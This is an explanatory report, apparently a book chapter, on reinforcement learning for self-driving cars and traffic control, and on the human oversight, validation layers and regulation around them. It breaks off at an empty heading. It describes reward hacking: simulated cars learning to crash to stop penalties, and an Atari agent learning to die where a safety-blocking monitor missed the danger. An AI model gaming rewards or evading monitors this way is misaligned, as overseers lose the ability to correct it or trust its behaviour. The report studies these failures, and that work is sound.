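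This reward is easy to measure because nobody has to define good driving, but it leaves a lot out. A car that weaves for 200 metres gets the same reward as one that drives straight for that distance, provided the safety driver doesn't intervene. Every failure also happens on a real road, where a person has to catch it. That may be acceptable when the car drifts out of an empty lane, but nobody could teach a car to avoid pedestrians this way.

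Developers now mostly train driving policies by imitation first and use RL second, in simulation.

### Why imitation comes first

A company with a fleet can record enormous amounts of human driving. A policy that copies it picks up lane discipline, courtesy and comfortable braking without anyone having to define them. In reinforcement learning (RL), the reward has to define them, and an incomplete reward can lead to very bad behavior. For example, a policy that loses points only for collisions can get a perfect score by staying parked. *Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu and colleagues, 2022), by a team mostly from Alphabet's robotaxi company Waymo, points out that RL alone can produce driving that is technically safe but unnatural, and that makes little progress where drivers have to coordinate with each other.

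RL from scratch also takes too much computing for the largest models. *CLEAR* (Shi, Cai and colleagues, 2026), a project at the chip company Qualcomm, first trained a vision-language-action model to drive from camera images by imitation, using about 3.1 million samples of expert driving. The team then ran 64 copies of the driving simulator CARLA for about six days, collecting 100 million steps of experience for RL. The RL stage learned only limited corrections to the path and speed that the imitation model proposed.

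RL helped much more in one test than in the other. On simulated routes of one to two kilometres with several dangerous events each, the imitation model completed none successfully, and the model with RL completed 25%. On a benchmark of 150-metre routes, an imitation-only model of nearly the same design succeeded 67.3% of the time and the version with RL 68.2%. The RL version was better at giving way and overtaking, but it scored 67.9% for obeying traffic signs, against 82.5% for the imitation-only model. RL can evidently damage existing skills in driving, as it did with the carrot-grasping robot.

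Imitation alone is not enough, because small errors compound and human drivers rarely demonstrate how to escape from a near-crash. In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) found that plain imitation could not handle complex driving even with 30 million examples. They added disturbances to the recorded driving, so that the training data included collisions and cars leaving the road, and penalized the model for those outcomes. The resulting model drove a real car. This was still imitation learning, but the penalties served some of the same purpose as a reward in RL.

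### Imitation plus a simple reward

Lu and colleagues combined the two methods in one objective:

maximise E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …] + λ E[log π(a | s)]

The first part is the expected return when the policy drives in simulation. The second part, the imitation objective, rewards the policy for giving a high probability to the action a that a human driver took in situation s. The logarithm of that probability is −0.69 if the probability is 0.5, and −4.61 if it is only 0.01. The weight λ sets how much imitation counts.

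Imitation and the reward both guide the policy in ordinary traffic, but the reward provides most of the guidance in unusual situations, where there may be no similar human example. The team alternated between the two, with one imitation update for every eight RL updates.

Because imitation covers most of what makes driving good, the reward could be very simple. It is the sum of two penalties. One starts when the car comes within a metre of another vehicle, and the other starts when it comes within a metre of the road's edge:

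collision term = min(distance to nearest vehicle − 1, 0)

road-edge term = −1 + distance inside the edge, limited to between −2 and 0

Distances are in metres, and the distance inside the edge is negative once the car has left the road.

| Situation | Collision term | Road-edge term | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m from a vehicle, 3 m inside the edge | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 m from a vehicle, 3 m inside the edge | −0.6 | 0 | −0.6 |
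| Touching a vehicle, 3 m inside the edge | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| 2 m from a vehicle, 0.5 m inside the edge | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 m from a vehicle, 1 m beyond the edge | 0 | −2 | −2 |

With these settings, a step spent a metre off the road is penalised twice as much as a step in contact with another vehicle. The reward also has no terms for red lights, comfort or progress, so the policy could learn about these only from the human examples. Gradual penalties produced fewer failures than a plain −1 for each collision or departure from the road, probably because they begin before the failure occurs.

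The discount factor was a low 0.92. If the policy acts 15 times a second, the rate at which the team sampled its data, a collision one second away counts about 29% as much as an immediate one, and a collision two seconds away about 8%. The policy therefore learns mostly to avoid imminent danger from the reward, and learns longer-term planning from imitation.

The data came from more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second segments. Most segments were uneventful, so the team used a classifier to find the difficult ones. It estimated how likely an existing Waymo planner was to have a collision or near miss in each segment. All the methods did best when trained on the hardest 10% of segments.

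The table gives the percentage of test segments in which the car hit something or left the road, after training on that hardest 10%. Progress is the distance along the route compared with the human driver's, over the full test set.

| Method | Hardest 1% | Hardest 10% | All segments | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation from recordings alone | 5.79 | 3.45 | 3.64 | 98% |
| Imitation in a closed-loop simulator | 4.21 | 2.57 | 2.45 | 97% |
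| RL alone | 4.33 | 4.11 | 5.60 | 71% |
| Imitation and RL | 2.59 | 2.01 | 2.81 | 88% |

On the hardest 1%, the combined method failed 38% less often than the best imitation method and 40% less often than RL alone. This is the study's main result, and it supports the idea that a reward helps most where human examples are scarce.

Over all segments, though, closed-loop imitation failed slightly less often than the combined policy. The combined policy also drove only 88% of the human distance, compared with 97% for closed-loop imitation. A slower car has fewer chances to hit something in ten seconds, so slower driving may account for part of the improvement. In a separate test, a small reward for progress recovered much of the lost distance with little effect on safety, while a large one made the policy less safe.

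The simulator may also have counted some harmless driving as failure, because other road users followed their recorded paths and did not react to the car. If the policy braked where the human had not, the recorded vehicle behind could drive into it. When the team examined 40 failures of each method, this kind of divergence accounted for 15 of the combined method's failures and 6 of the closed-loop imitation method's. A real driver would have braked in some of those cases. But replay does not account for all of the combined method's failures, since seven came from encroaching on another lane. The imitation method had no failures of that kind.

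Lu and colleagues did all of this testing in simulation. The study shows how RL can improve a driving policy, but not how such a policy performs on the road.

### Waymo's two training loops

Waymo has since said that RL is part of how it trains the software in its robotaxis. In December 2025, Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* described three components: the Driver, which controls the car, the Simulator, which generates the traffic and sensor data around it, and the Critic, which judges the driving. (In actor-critic algorithms, "critic" means the network that estimates future reward. Waymo's Critic is a broader evaluation system.)

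Waymo first builds each component as a large "teacher" model, which is too big to run in a car or in simulations covering hundreds of millions of miles. It then trains a smaller "student" model to reproduce the teacher's behaviour. A student version of the Driver runs in the car, where a separate layer checks its planned path.

Training happens in two loops. The inner loop is ordinary reinforcement learning, in which the Driver practises in the Simulator and receives rewards or penalties for its actions.

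The outer loop is slower and starts with real driving:

1. The Critic searches records of the robotaxis' driving for poor behaviour.
2. Waymo generates a better alternative for each event and adds it to the Driver's training data.
3. The new version drives in the Simulator, and the Critic checks whether the problem has gone.
4. Waymo releases the new version once its safety process finds no unreasonable risk.

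If a robotaxi brakes too sharply behind a delivery van, the Critic flags the event, Waymo produces a version with smoother braking, and the next Driver learns from that version. Learning from corrected examples is closer to imitation than to RL, except that the examples come from the car's own driving instead of a human's. Waymo says its autonomous mileage now far exceeds the manual driving it once relied on.

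Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026) explains further why the inner loop needs a reactive simulator. Unlike the replayed traffic that Lu and colleagues used, the other drivers in Waymo's simulation respond when the robotaxi swerves or brakes, so the Driver can learn from the results. The Critic assesses safety, compliance with traffic law, smoothness and comfort, far more than the two penalties in the 2022 study covered. It examines millions of road miles a week, along with tens of billions in simulation.

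The simulator can also produce events that the fleet has rarely or never encountered. In February 2026, Waymo introduced a generative version built on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that creates interactive 3D environments. Waymo's version generates matching camera and lidar data (distances measured with laser pulses) for scenes such as a tornado, a flooded street or an elephant in the road. Waymo can also change a recorded drive to see what would have happened if the robotaxi had gone ahead instead of yielding. In its announcement, Waymo describes the simulator as a way to prepare and test the Driver but does not say how much RL takes place in it.

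Waymo argues that without a good Critic, the Driver would be evaluating itself. Using separate models reduces that risk, but the Driver, Simulator and Critic all come from the same underlying model, which Waymo calls its Foundation Model. If that model consistently mispredicted how cyclists behave, the Simulator could generate unrealistic cyclists, the Driver could learn to deal with them, and the Critic could rate the resulting driving as good. The outer loop is an important check on the inner one because records from real streets should eventually expose such an error.

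These are a company's statements about its own product, and they are less informative than a published experiment. The December 2025 account does not give the reward's terms or weights, or compare the Driver with a version trained without RL. Lu and colleagues made such a comparison, but for a research policy in a simpler simulator. It is reasonable to believe that RL helps train Waymo's robotaxis, but Waymo's safety record cannot show how much RL contributes, because the record also reflects the sensors, maps, imitation learning, onboard checks and the people who support the fleet.

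### A full set of penalties from Baidu

Baidu, which runs the robotaxi service Apollo Go, has published a more complete recipe. *Apollo World* (Baidu World Model Team, 2026), released in November, describes a simulator in which learned policies control the surrounding cars, cyclists and pedestrians. The penalties below train these simulated road users, not the robotaxi's own driving software, but the problem is similar because the simulated cars also have to reach a destination without hitting anyone.

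Baidu trains the road users in three stages. They first learn to predict recorded movements. Next they practise from situations that their own earlier predictions created, so they learn to recover from small errors. These two stages contain no explicit penalty for a crash. RL adds one in the third stage, together with five others:

| Penalty | When it applies | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | Overlap with another road user | −10 |
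| Crossing a barrier | Part of the road user crosses a hard boundary | −10 |
| Proximity | Less than a safe distance from another road user | −2 |
| Sideways deviation | Distance to the side of the recorded path | −1 |
| Overall deviation | Average distance from the recorded movement, up to a cap | −0.2 |
| Slowness | Speed well below the recorded speed | −0.15 |

Every term is a penalty, so the best score is zero. If the team measures deviation in metres, a simulated car that moves a metre sideways to avoid a crash loses about 1 point per step instead of 10. The slowness penalty discourages the cars from avoiding collisions by stopping, but it is small enough that waiting for a pedestrian is still penalised much less than hitting one.

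Three further restraints keep the road users close to human behaviour. The algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), limits how much each update can change the policy. A penalty discourages drift from a frozen copy of the model. The imitation objectives stay active during RL, at reduced weights.

RL cut the share of simulated road users involved in collisions from 1.51% to 0.60%, and collisions with the robotaxi from 0.32% to 0.07%. The share reaching their goal rose from 81.4% to 83.4%. The average distance from the recorded movements rose from 0.74 to 0.78 metres over four seconds. This is expected, because a policy that avoids more crashes will sometimes depart from the recording. Baidu measured these results without the conventional planner that normally takes over when a road user's next move fails a check.

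The team then tested Apollo Go's robotaxi driving software among these road users. In ordinary scenes, 92.3% of runs ended without a collision when the surrounding traffic replayed its recorded movements, compared with 98.9% when it was reactive. Many of the replay collisions were evidently artefacts like those in Waymo's study.

Considerate simulated drivers can prevent collisions that a robotaxi's mistakes would otherwise cause. In a set of busy scenes, the rate of collisions with the robotaxi rose from 2.1% to 15.6% when Baidu changed the other road users from their most cautious setting to their most aggressive. This matters for RL as well as for testing. A driving policy trained only among cautious road users could learn to pull out in front of them, because they always brake.

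### Smoothing traffic on Interstate 24

A trial near Nashville, Tennessee, is a much better documented case of a learned policy on a public road. The policy adjusted the cruise control of ordinary cars to try to reduce stop-and-go waves, which is a narrower task than driving a robotaxi.

Stop-and-go waves can form in traffic without an accident or a bottleneck. One driver brakes slightly, the next brakes a little harder, and further back the traffic stops. A car that leaves a larger gap can slow down gently instead of passing the wave on. This does not require RL. In an earlier experiment, 21 human-driven cars and one automated car drove around a circular track. The automated car followed a hand-written rule and reduced the fuel consumption of all the cars by 20% to 40%.

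Imitating people would have been a poor start here, because human driving causes the traffic waves. The team, a group of universities working with car manufacturers, developed one imitation policy, but it copied a hand-designed controller. In *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening*, Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues (2024) trained the main learned controller in a simulator using PPO, an RL algorithm.

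The simulator was deliberately simple. A leading car replayed a recorded drive on Interstate 24, and the learning car and 24 simulated human drivers followed it in a single lane. A standard car-following formula controlled the simulated drivers, with settings that made traffic waves grow as they do on a real motorway. This setup ran much faster than a simulation of the whole road and needed less calibration.

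The first version of the reward contained only penalties, for the car's own fuel use and for hard acceleration, and simulated cars learned to crash because this stopped the penalties. For example, if each step carries a penalty of 1 point and 500 steps remain, driving on loses 500 points, ignoring discounting, while crashing immediately loses none. Adding a bonus of 1 point for each step and a penalty for unsuitable gaps did not fix the problem.

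The crashes stopped when the team counted the fuel use of the 24 cars behind as well and made the policy look further ahead. This version improved simulated fuel economy by 20%, but it kept the largest gap allowed, so the team added a small penalty for large gaps. The version on the road used this reward:

r = 1 − c₁a² − c₂(v − v*)² − c₃F − c₄G

Here, a is the car's acceleration, v is its speed and v* is a target speed. F is the average fuel consumption of the car and the cars behind it. G is 1 when the gap is too small or too large and 0 otherwise. The c's are weights.

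### What the policy controlled

The target speed came from a separate planner on a central server, which was not the learned part of the system. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* that the planner combined reports from the test cars with commercial traffic data, which was about three minutes old and covered stretches of roughly half a mile. The planner sent target speeds to the cars over the mobile network.

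The learned policy then chose the maximum speed and following gap for a Nissan Rogue's adaptive cruise control. The gap could be 1.2, 1.5 or 2.0 seconds, which at 60 mph is about 32, 40 or 54 metres. The policy's inputs included the car's recent speeds, the target speed and whether there was a vehicle within about 80 metres, but not the distance to that vehicle.

Nissan's system measured the distance to the car ahead by radar and decided how hard to accelerate or brake. If the policy chose 60 mph behind a car doing 30, the cruise control would still follow at 30. The policy therefore had less influence over traffic than if it had controlled acceleration directly, but this arrangement preserved the manufacturer's safety functions and let the team use many more cars.

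After drivers complained about comfort, the team also limited the speed setting. It could be at most 15 mph below or 5 mph above the car's average speed over the last second, and had to stay between 20 and 73 mph. For example, if the car had averaged 40 mph, an output of 60 mph became a setting of 45 mph.

The policy consisted of two networks, one for speeds below 60 mph and one for speeds above. The low-speed network worked well in congestion, but in a simulation of free-flowing traffic it raised fuel economy by slowing everyone from about 72 mph to 52. The high-speed network left such traffic almost unchanged.

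The system controlled only speed, so the drivers steered, watched the road and chose when to change lanes within their instructions. The team recruited 170 drivers and trained them in person. About 100 drove at a time, on two fixed routes during the morning rush hour. The policy ran only westbound, where the congestion was.

### A week of faults and fixes

The trial ran from 14 to 18 November 2022. The daily log shows how much of the difficulty lay outside the learned policy:

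| Day | Main fleet | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | More than 80 Nissans with ordinary cruise control | In five cars testing RL: slow response, missing target speeds, a speed setting of 59 mph at a standstill |
| Tuesday | None, because of bad weather | None listed |
| Wednesday | More than 80 Nissans with RL | Some eastbound locations counted as westbound; planner offline for about 10 minutes |
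| Thursday | More than 80 Nissans with RL | Planner slow or unresponsive |
| Friday | 100 Nissans with RL | None listed |

The 59 mph setting shows why it was useful to leave the manufacturer's cruise control in charge of braking. The experimental software set only a maximum speed, so even when that speed was wrong, the radar-based cruise control still had to keep its distance from the car in front.

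Accounts of the fleet differ slightly. Jang and colleagues describe 100 Nissans, while Lee and colleagues describe 100 cars that also included Cadillacs and Toyotas. The Toyotas used a different controller. *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023) says that the team tested several controllers during the week, some based on mathematical models and some on AI. The policy clearly ran on many cars, but the exact number at any one time is uncertain.

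### Did it save fuel?

The headline improvement of about 9% in fuel economy comes from a simulation of congested traffic in which 4% of the cars used the policy. In other simulations, the result varied widely with the traffic. Fuel economy rose by about 3% at a bottleneck and by 21% or 30% in a stop-and-go wave, depending on the version of the speed planner. It did not change in free-flowing traffic. Some hand-designed controllers did slightly better than the learned policy at the bottleneck but worse in the wave.

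The real cars probably made up a smaller share of traffic than the simulated ones. *CIRCLES*, the project's report for the US Department of Energy, puts the real cars at more than 2% of local traffic.

To measure the effect on the road, the team used 276 cameras along 4.2 miles of the motorway. Software extracted about 600,000 vehicle tracks each morning. It estimated each vehicle's fuel consumption from its type, speed and acceleration, and from the slope of the road. The surrounding cars' fuel use was not measured directly.

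Jang and colleagues also could not observe the same traffic without the test cars, and they considered traffic too variable from day to day for a simple comparison. Instead, they compared vehicles at different distances behind the nearest car with the system switched on. Vehicles close behind such a car had a lower average speed, less variation in speed and lower average fuel consumption than vehicles further back. On Friday, when traffic was slower, a statistical measure of the spread in speed and acceleration was 29% smaller within 300 metres of a test car than between 300 and 600 metres.

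Several measures fit this pattern, which is what smoother traffic would produce. But the fuel result is weaker than it looks, because the team compared fuel burned per unit of time, and the vehicles near the test cars were also slower. A car that burns 1 gallon an hour at 30 mph uses a third less fuel per hour than one that burns 1.5 gallons an hour at 45 mph, but both get 30 miles per gallon.

Traffic density could produce some of the same pattern. In a dense jam, the test cars are closer together, so a vehicle near one is more likely to be in slow traffic even if the policy has no effect. Comparing days is also difficult because the only day without a main fleet of test cars, Tuesday, had bad weather. Jang and colleagues call their findings preliminary and say further analysis could change them.

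Even if the cars did smooth the traffic, the learned policy would not have been the only cause, because the speed planner chose the target speeds. A hand-written rule following the same targets might have achieved much of the same effect. The team could have separated the effects of the policy and the planner by alternating the learned policy, a simpler controller and ordinary cruise control over many mornings, as Luo and colleagues alternated controllers in their cooling plants. One week was too short for that, especially since the learned policy ran on the main fleet for only three mornings and the planner had faults on two of them.

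## What checks a learned driver once it is on the road?

In the Interstate 24 trial, every car had a person at the wheel, and the manufacturer's cruise control set how hard the car braked. A robotaxi has nobody at the wheel, and its support staff are mostly too far away to react within a second, so other software in the car has to catch a bad plan in time.

### From the planned path to the wheels

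According to Waymo's December 2025 account, a separate validation layer checks the car's planned trajectory before the car follows it. A trajectory is a path with a time attached to each point, and three networks help produce it. One combines the camera, lidar and radar data. A second, built with Google's Gemini model, interprets unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle beside an otherwise clear lane. A third uses both results to predict what other road users will do and generate the trajectory.

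This check is possible because the networks output explicit objects, their attributes and the layout of the road, as well as numerical codes that only another network can use. Software can compare a trajectory with a cyclist's position much more easily than with an uninterpreted string of numbers.

Waymo's August 2026 account describes a layer that tests every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law, and blocks any that would break a limit or risk a collision. Some physical checks need only arithmetic. A car travelling at 15 metres per second (about 34 mph) that brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs 18.75 metres to stop, so a plan to hold that speed with a stationary lorry 15 metres ahead should fail. Compliance with traffic law is harder to check. Before software can apply the rule about stopping for school buses, it has to recognise the bus and tell whether its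 red lights are flashing, which takes learned perception.

Waymo calls the layer independent, but also says it is AI-based and draws on RL. That probably makes it harder to verify than the simple monitors used in runtime assurance. The check may still be useful, because a network trained with different data and a different reward may fail in different situations from the driver.

Safety depends most on how often the driver and the layer that checks it fail together. Suppose the driver proposes a dangerous trajectory once in 10,000 plans, and the layer misses 1% of dangerous trajectories. If the failures are unrelated, a dangerous plan gets through once in a million plans. If the layer tends to fail in the same situations as the driver and misses half of its dangerous plans, one gets through every 20,000 plans.

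The driver and the layer that checks it may miss the same things, because in Waymo's December account, the network that generates the trajectories also supplies signals for validating them. If the perception system misses a pedestrian, the plan and the check could both be wrong. Waymo could address this concern by publishing how often the layer catches the driver's real mistakes, but neither account includes that figure.

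### Removing the check in simulation

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners*, measured what a check of this general kind contributes. They added it to VAD, an existing learned planner, without retraining the planner. Their system repeats four steps in the CARLA simulator:

1. VAD proposes a path for the next three seconds and predicts how nearby road users will move.
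2. An optimiser generates up to ten alternatives that balance progress against the risk of conflict.
3. A feasibility test draws a rectangle around the car and each predicted road user at every quarter of a second. It discards any path on which the gap falls below 5 cm.
4. The car follows the best remaining path. If none remains, it follows the centre of its route, aiming for the speed it already had.

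A forward radar also limits the car's speed when it is closing on something, whatever VAD predicts. With distances in metres and speeds in metres per second, the limit is the highest speed v that satisfies

0.4v + v²/8 ≤ d − 2

where d is the distance to the obstacle. The first term is the distance covered during a reaction time of 0.4 seconds, and the second is the braking distance. With an obstacle 20 metres ahead, the car may travel at up to 10.5 metres per second, or about 23 mph.

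The team then removed one part at a time and drove the same 36 routes:

| Version | Collisions | Collisions per km | Routes completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 10 | 3.18 | 22 |
| No feasibility test | 17 | 5.40 | 20 |
| No radar limit, backup path or smoother braking | 16 | 4.98 | 22 |
| No incentive for progress | 2 | 0.79 | 15 |

Without the feasibility test, collisions rose from 10 to 17. The distance driven hardly changed, so the test was not preventing collisions just by keeping the car still. With so few collisions, part of the difference could be due to chance. The last row has the fewest collisions but also the fewest completed routes, and a car that stalls may never reach the dangerous part of a route.

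The test relies on the planner's own predictions, a weakness that Waymo's layer may share. If VAD expects a pedestrian to wait at the kerb, the test can approve a path that hits the pedestrian if they step out instead. Hu and colleagues say that passing the test is not a formal safety certificate. The test also considers only each road user's most likely movement. When the team required clearance from every movement with a probability of at least 10%, the share of situations in which no path passed rose from 11.2% to 22.6%. A stricter test therefore relies more on the backup.

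Across the benchmark's 220 routes, the complete system still had 97 collisions, compared with 117 for VAD alone. It is also currently too slow for a real car. VAD and the added planning together took about 232 milliseconds per control step, while the simulator was set to 50 milliseconds and paused until the result was ready.

### Test drivers

Before a robotaxi carries passengers without a driver, a person usually sits at the wheel and takes over when it makes a mistake. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that Waymo, which operates in 15 US cities, expands through closed-course trials and phased testing on public roads.

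California requires a similar sequence. In *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), the state's Department of Motor Vehicles describes the rules it adopted in April. A company must test with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply to run a commercial service. For cars, each phase of testing must cover at least 50,000 miles.

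Fifty thousand miles is a low minimum for finding rare faults. Waymo's whole fleet was driving more than four million miles a week in February 2026, a rate that covers 50,000 miles in about two hours. A test driver also protects people only during the test, and once the service is driverless, later software versions reach cars with nobody at the wheel.

### Remote staff

In an ambiguous situation, a Waymo car can send a question to a remote assistance agent. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says agents answer specific requests and do not drive the cars or watch them continuously. The car's software can accept or reject their advice. A separate Event Response Team, based entirely in the United States, handles more complex tasks such as coordinating with emergency services after a crash.

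As of 17 February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote staff on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43. By the end of November the fleet had grown to 4,488. If the number on duty had stayed at 70, there would have been about one for every 64 cars.

Futurism reports that about half the agents work from centres in two Philippine cities, and the rest from centres in Arizona and Michigan. The median one-way delay is 150 milliseconds for the American centres and 250 for those abroad. A car at 30 mph travels about 3.4 metres in 250 milliseconds. That delay would be serious if the agent were steering, but it matters much less when the car is stopped and the agent only has to send an answer.

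Waymo's remote assistance staff have very little direct control over its cars. According to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*, some US staff can prompt a stopped car to move forward a short distance at 2 mph to get out of a traffic lane, but Waymo said it had never used this outside training. Tesla's staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph, the company told the office of US Senator Edward Markey, which questioned seven companies about remote assistance in early 2026.

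The resulting report, *Remote Back Seat Operators* from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, found that no federal standards governed this work. Waymo required its overseas agents to hold a local driving licence but not an American one. Several companies said their cars would typically pull over if they could not reach an agent in time. All seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff help the cars. Without that number, outsiders cannot tell whether remote assistance is an occasional convenience or something the cars depend on every few miles. Even a modest rate of requests would give agents many chances to make a mistake.

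### Approving a release

People at Waymo also decide whether new software passes the company's safety process and goes onto the road. Two of the groups involved appear in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety. A Field Safety Committee can order an urgent fix outside the normal release schedule, and a Safety Board decides whether a problem calls for a recall.

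Waymo installs a fix across its fleet in stages, much as Loon did with its balloons. This limits the harm from a fault that appears quickly, but one that depends on an uncommon situation may not appear until every car has the software.

### What regulators require

In the United States, states decide whether driverless cars may use their roads, while the federal safety regulator, NHTSA, deals with crashes and defects. In 2021 NHTSA ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems. It can also investigate a suspected defect and press the company for a recall. A recall to fix software often means an update, which may not require taking the car to a workshop.

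Besides a permit, California's April rules require a company to present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that its vehicles and operations are safe. It must also report its mileage, system failures, hard braking and stuck cars. Remote staff must meet training and licensing standards. The company must answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds, and when officials close off an area, it has two minutes to direct its cars to leave.

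Police can now also formally report a driverless car's traffic violations. Under California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), in effect since 1 July, an officer who sees a violation can issue a notice to the company. The company must send the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer believed the car had put people at risk of injury. A company that misses the deadline can lose its permit.

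The DMV can restrict where, when and how fast a company's cars drive, and it used this power against Waymo in November 2026. Three Waymo cars had entered a construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, and another had tried to pass police who were slowing traffic on a different freeway. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that the DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November until the company could show it had corrected the problem. Waymo had made changes after similar incidents in May, but they did not prevent these.

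Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts 11 closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November, none with a collision or injury. One of the two recalls covered these incidents, and the other covered cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. Each appears to have applied to the entire fleet. Keeping the cars off freeways was a temporary remedy, but it was reliable because it didn't require anyone to correct the driving software first.

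In the European Union, an authority has to approve a type of vehicle before a company can sell it, whereas American manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards. EU Regulation 2022/1426 sets the requirements for fully automated vehicles, including an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, physical tests, and reports on incidents after the vehicles enter service. UN Regulation No. 157, which took effect in 2021, covers a more limited system that keeps a car in its lane on a motorway while the driver stays ready to take over. It first allowed speeds of up to 60 km/h, and a later amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h.

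### Stopped school buses

In Texas, drivers must stop and stay stopped for a school bus showing its stop signals, because children may be crossing the road. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to do this.

The fault came from two features that each seem reasonable alone. Waymo had designed its software to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including buses. On 20 August it released a version with a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do, and by mid-September that version was in wide use. With the new predictions, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and moved the car on. In its recall report, Waymo attributes the fault to this change in prediction and does not mention RL.

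The validation layer evidently did not prevent these violations, although passing the bus broke traffic law. Waymo has described the layer only in general terms, so it may not have applied that rule, or it may have worked from the same mistaken prediction.

Waymo's monitoring picked up the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then continued before the bus had retracted its stop arm. The company connected that event to the fault only later. In September, an Atlanta television station also broadcast video of a Waymo car driving around a school bus. According to Michigan Public (2025), NHTSA opened an investigation in October in response to a media report.

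Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while studying a rise in such events. On 30 October the Field Safety Committee approved an urgent fix, which prioritized staying stopped for the bus over getting out of its way. Waymo validated the fix and installed it on all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November, finishing eight weeks after the first known case.

The school district in Austin, Texas, was not satisfied. Its buses can carry cameras that record vehicles passing illegally, so it had evidence that did not depend on Waymo's sensors or software. Community Impact's *Waymo recalls software after self driving cars pass Austin ISD school buses* (2025) reports that on 20 November the district asked Waymo to stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m.

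Four days later, the head of NHTSA's defects office emailed Waymo to ask whether it had done so, whether it had fixed the software and whether it planned a recall (Topka, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). The district had documented 19 violations by then. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo refused to suspend service because it believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses.

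On 2 December the Safety Board reviewed the problem, along with how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, and decided on a recall. Waymo filed it on 10 December, listing 12 traffic citations and no collisions. Every car already had the update, so the recall did not change how they drove, but it put the cause and the dates on the public record.

The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, describes a later violation in its preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin correctly stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus.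 Nobody was hurt. Five other vehicles also passed the bus during the same stop.

This failure differed from the one in the recall because the car had stopped and a person gave the wrong answer. Waymo had told the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey that its software can reject bad advice, but the office cites the incident as a reason to doubt that this protection is reliable. It is hard to see how the software could have rejected this answer, since it had requested help on the exact point it was uncertain about. A more cautious design could keep the car stopped until a second agent agreed, since a longer wait is a minor problem compared with the risk of hitting a child.

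On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 cars, into whether the 2025 fix had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said it had updated the whole fleet. Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citations since March, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026). That suggests some improvement, but schools were closed for part of that time, and a violation leads to a citation only if somebody sees or records it.

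## What do people do while a robot arm learns on real hardware?

Unlike Waymo's cars, which learn by trial and error in a simulator, some robot arms learn on the real machine, usually because the task depends on contact that is hard to simulate, such as a plug scraping along the edge of its socket. A person normally stays beside the arm during training.

People first demonstrate the task, because random movements would almost never push a plug into a socket, and a policy that never succeeds has no reward to learn from. They also label each attempt as a success or failure, or train software to do so. They put the objects back between attempts and stop the arm before it breaks something.

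### Blocking mistakes in Atari games

An early study of human oversight used video games, where mistakes do no physical damage. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) asked whether a program could learn without making any catastrophic mistakes. They classed certain events in three Atari games as catastrophic, such as losing a life on the first level of Road Runner. For the first four and a half hours of training, a person watched every frame of the slowed-down game and replaced each catastrophic action with a safe one. The program also received a penalty for each catastrophic action it tried. A neural network called the Blocker then learned to copy the person's decisions and took over for the rest of training.

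The program learned Pong and Space Invaders without a catastrophe. A comparison program that received large penalties but had nothing to block its actions never stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong, this was because its network kept forgetting what it had learned about the danger and had to repeat the mistake.

The labour was a bigger problem. The time a person has to watch is

time = seconds per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

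For Pong this came to 0.8 × 166 × 120 seconds, or about 4.4 hours. The program attempted a catastrophe once every 166 observations because it was still untrained. After it learned to avoid the danger, it did so only about once every 100,000 observations. Collecting the same 120 examples from the trained program would have taken 110 days. For a harder game, Montezuma's Revenge, the team estimated at least a year.

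The Blocker also missed some dangers. In Road Runner, dying at the right moment let the program replay part of the first level, where it scored more points than on the second. After 16 million frames, it learned to die at a place at the top of the screen where an early version of the Blocker did not detect the danger. The team corrected mistakes in the Blocker's training labels, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20 but not to zero.

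### How HIL-SERL trains an arm

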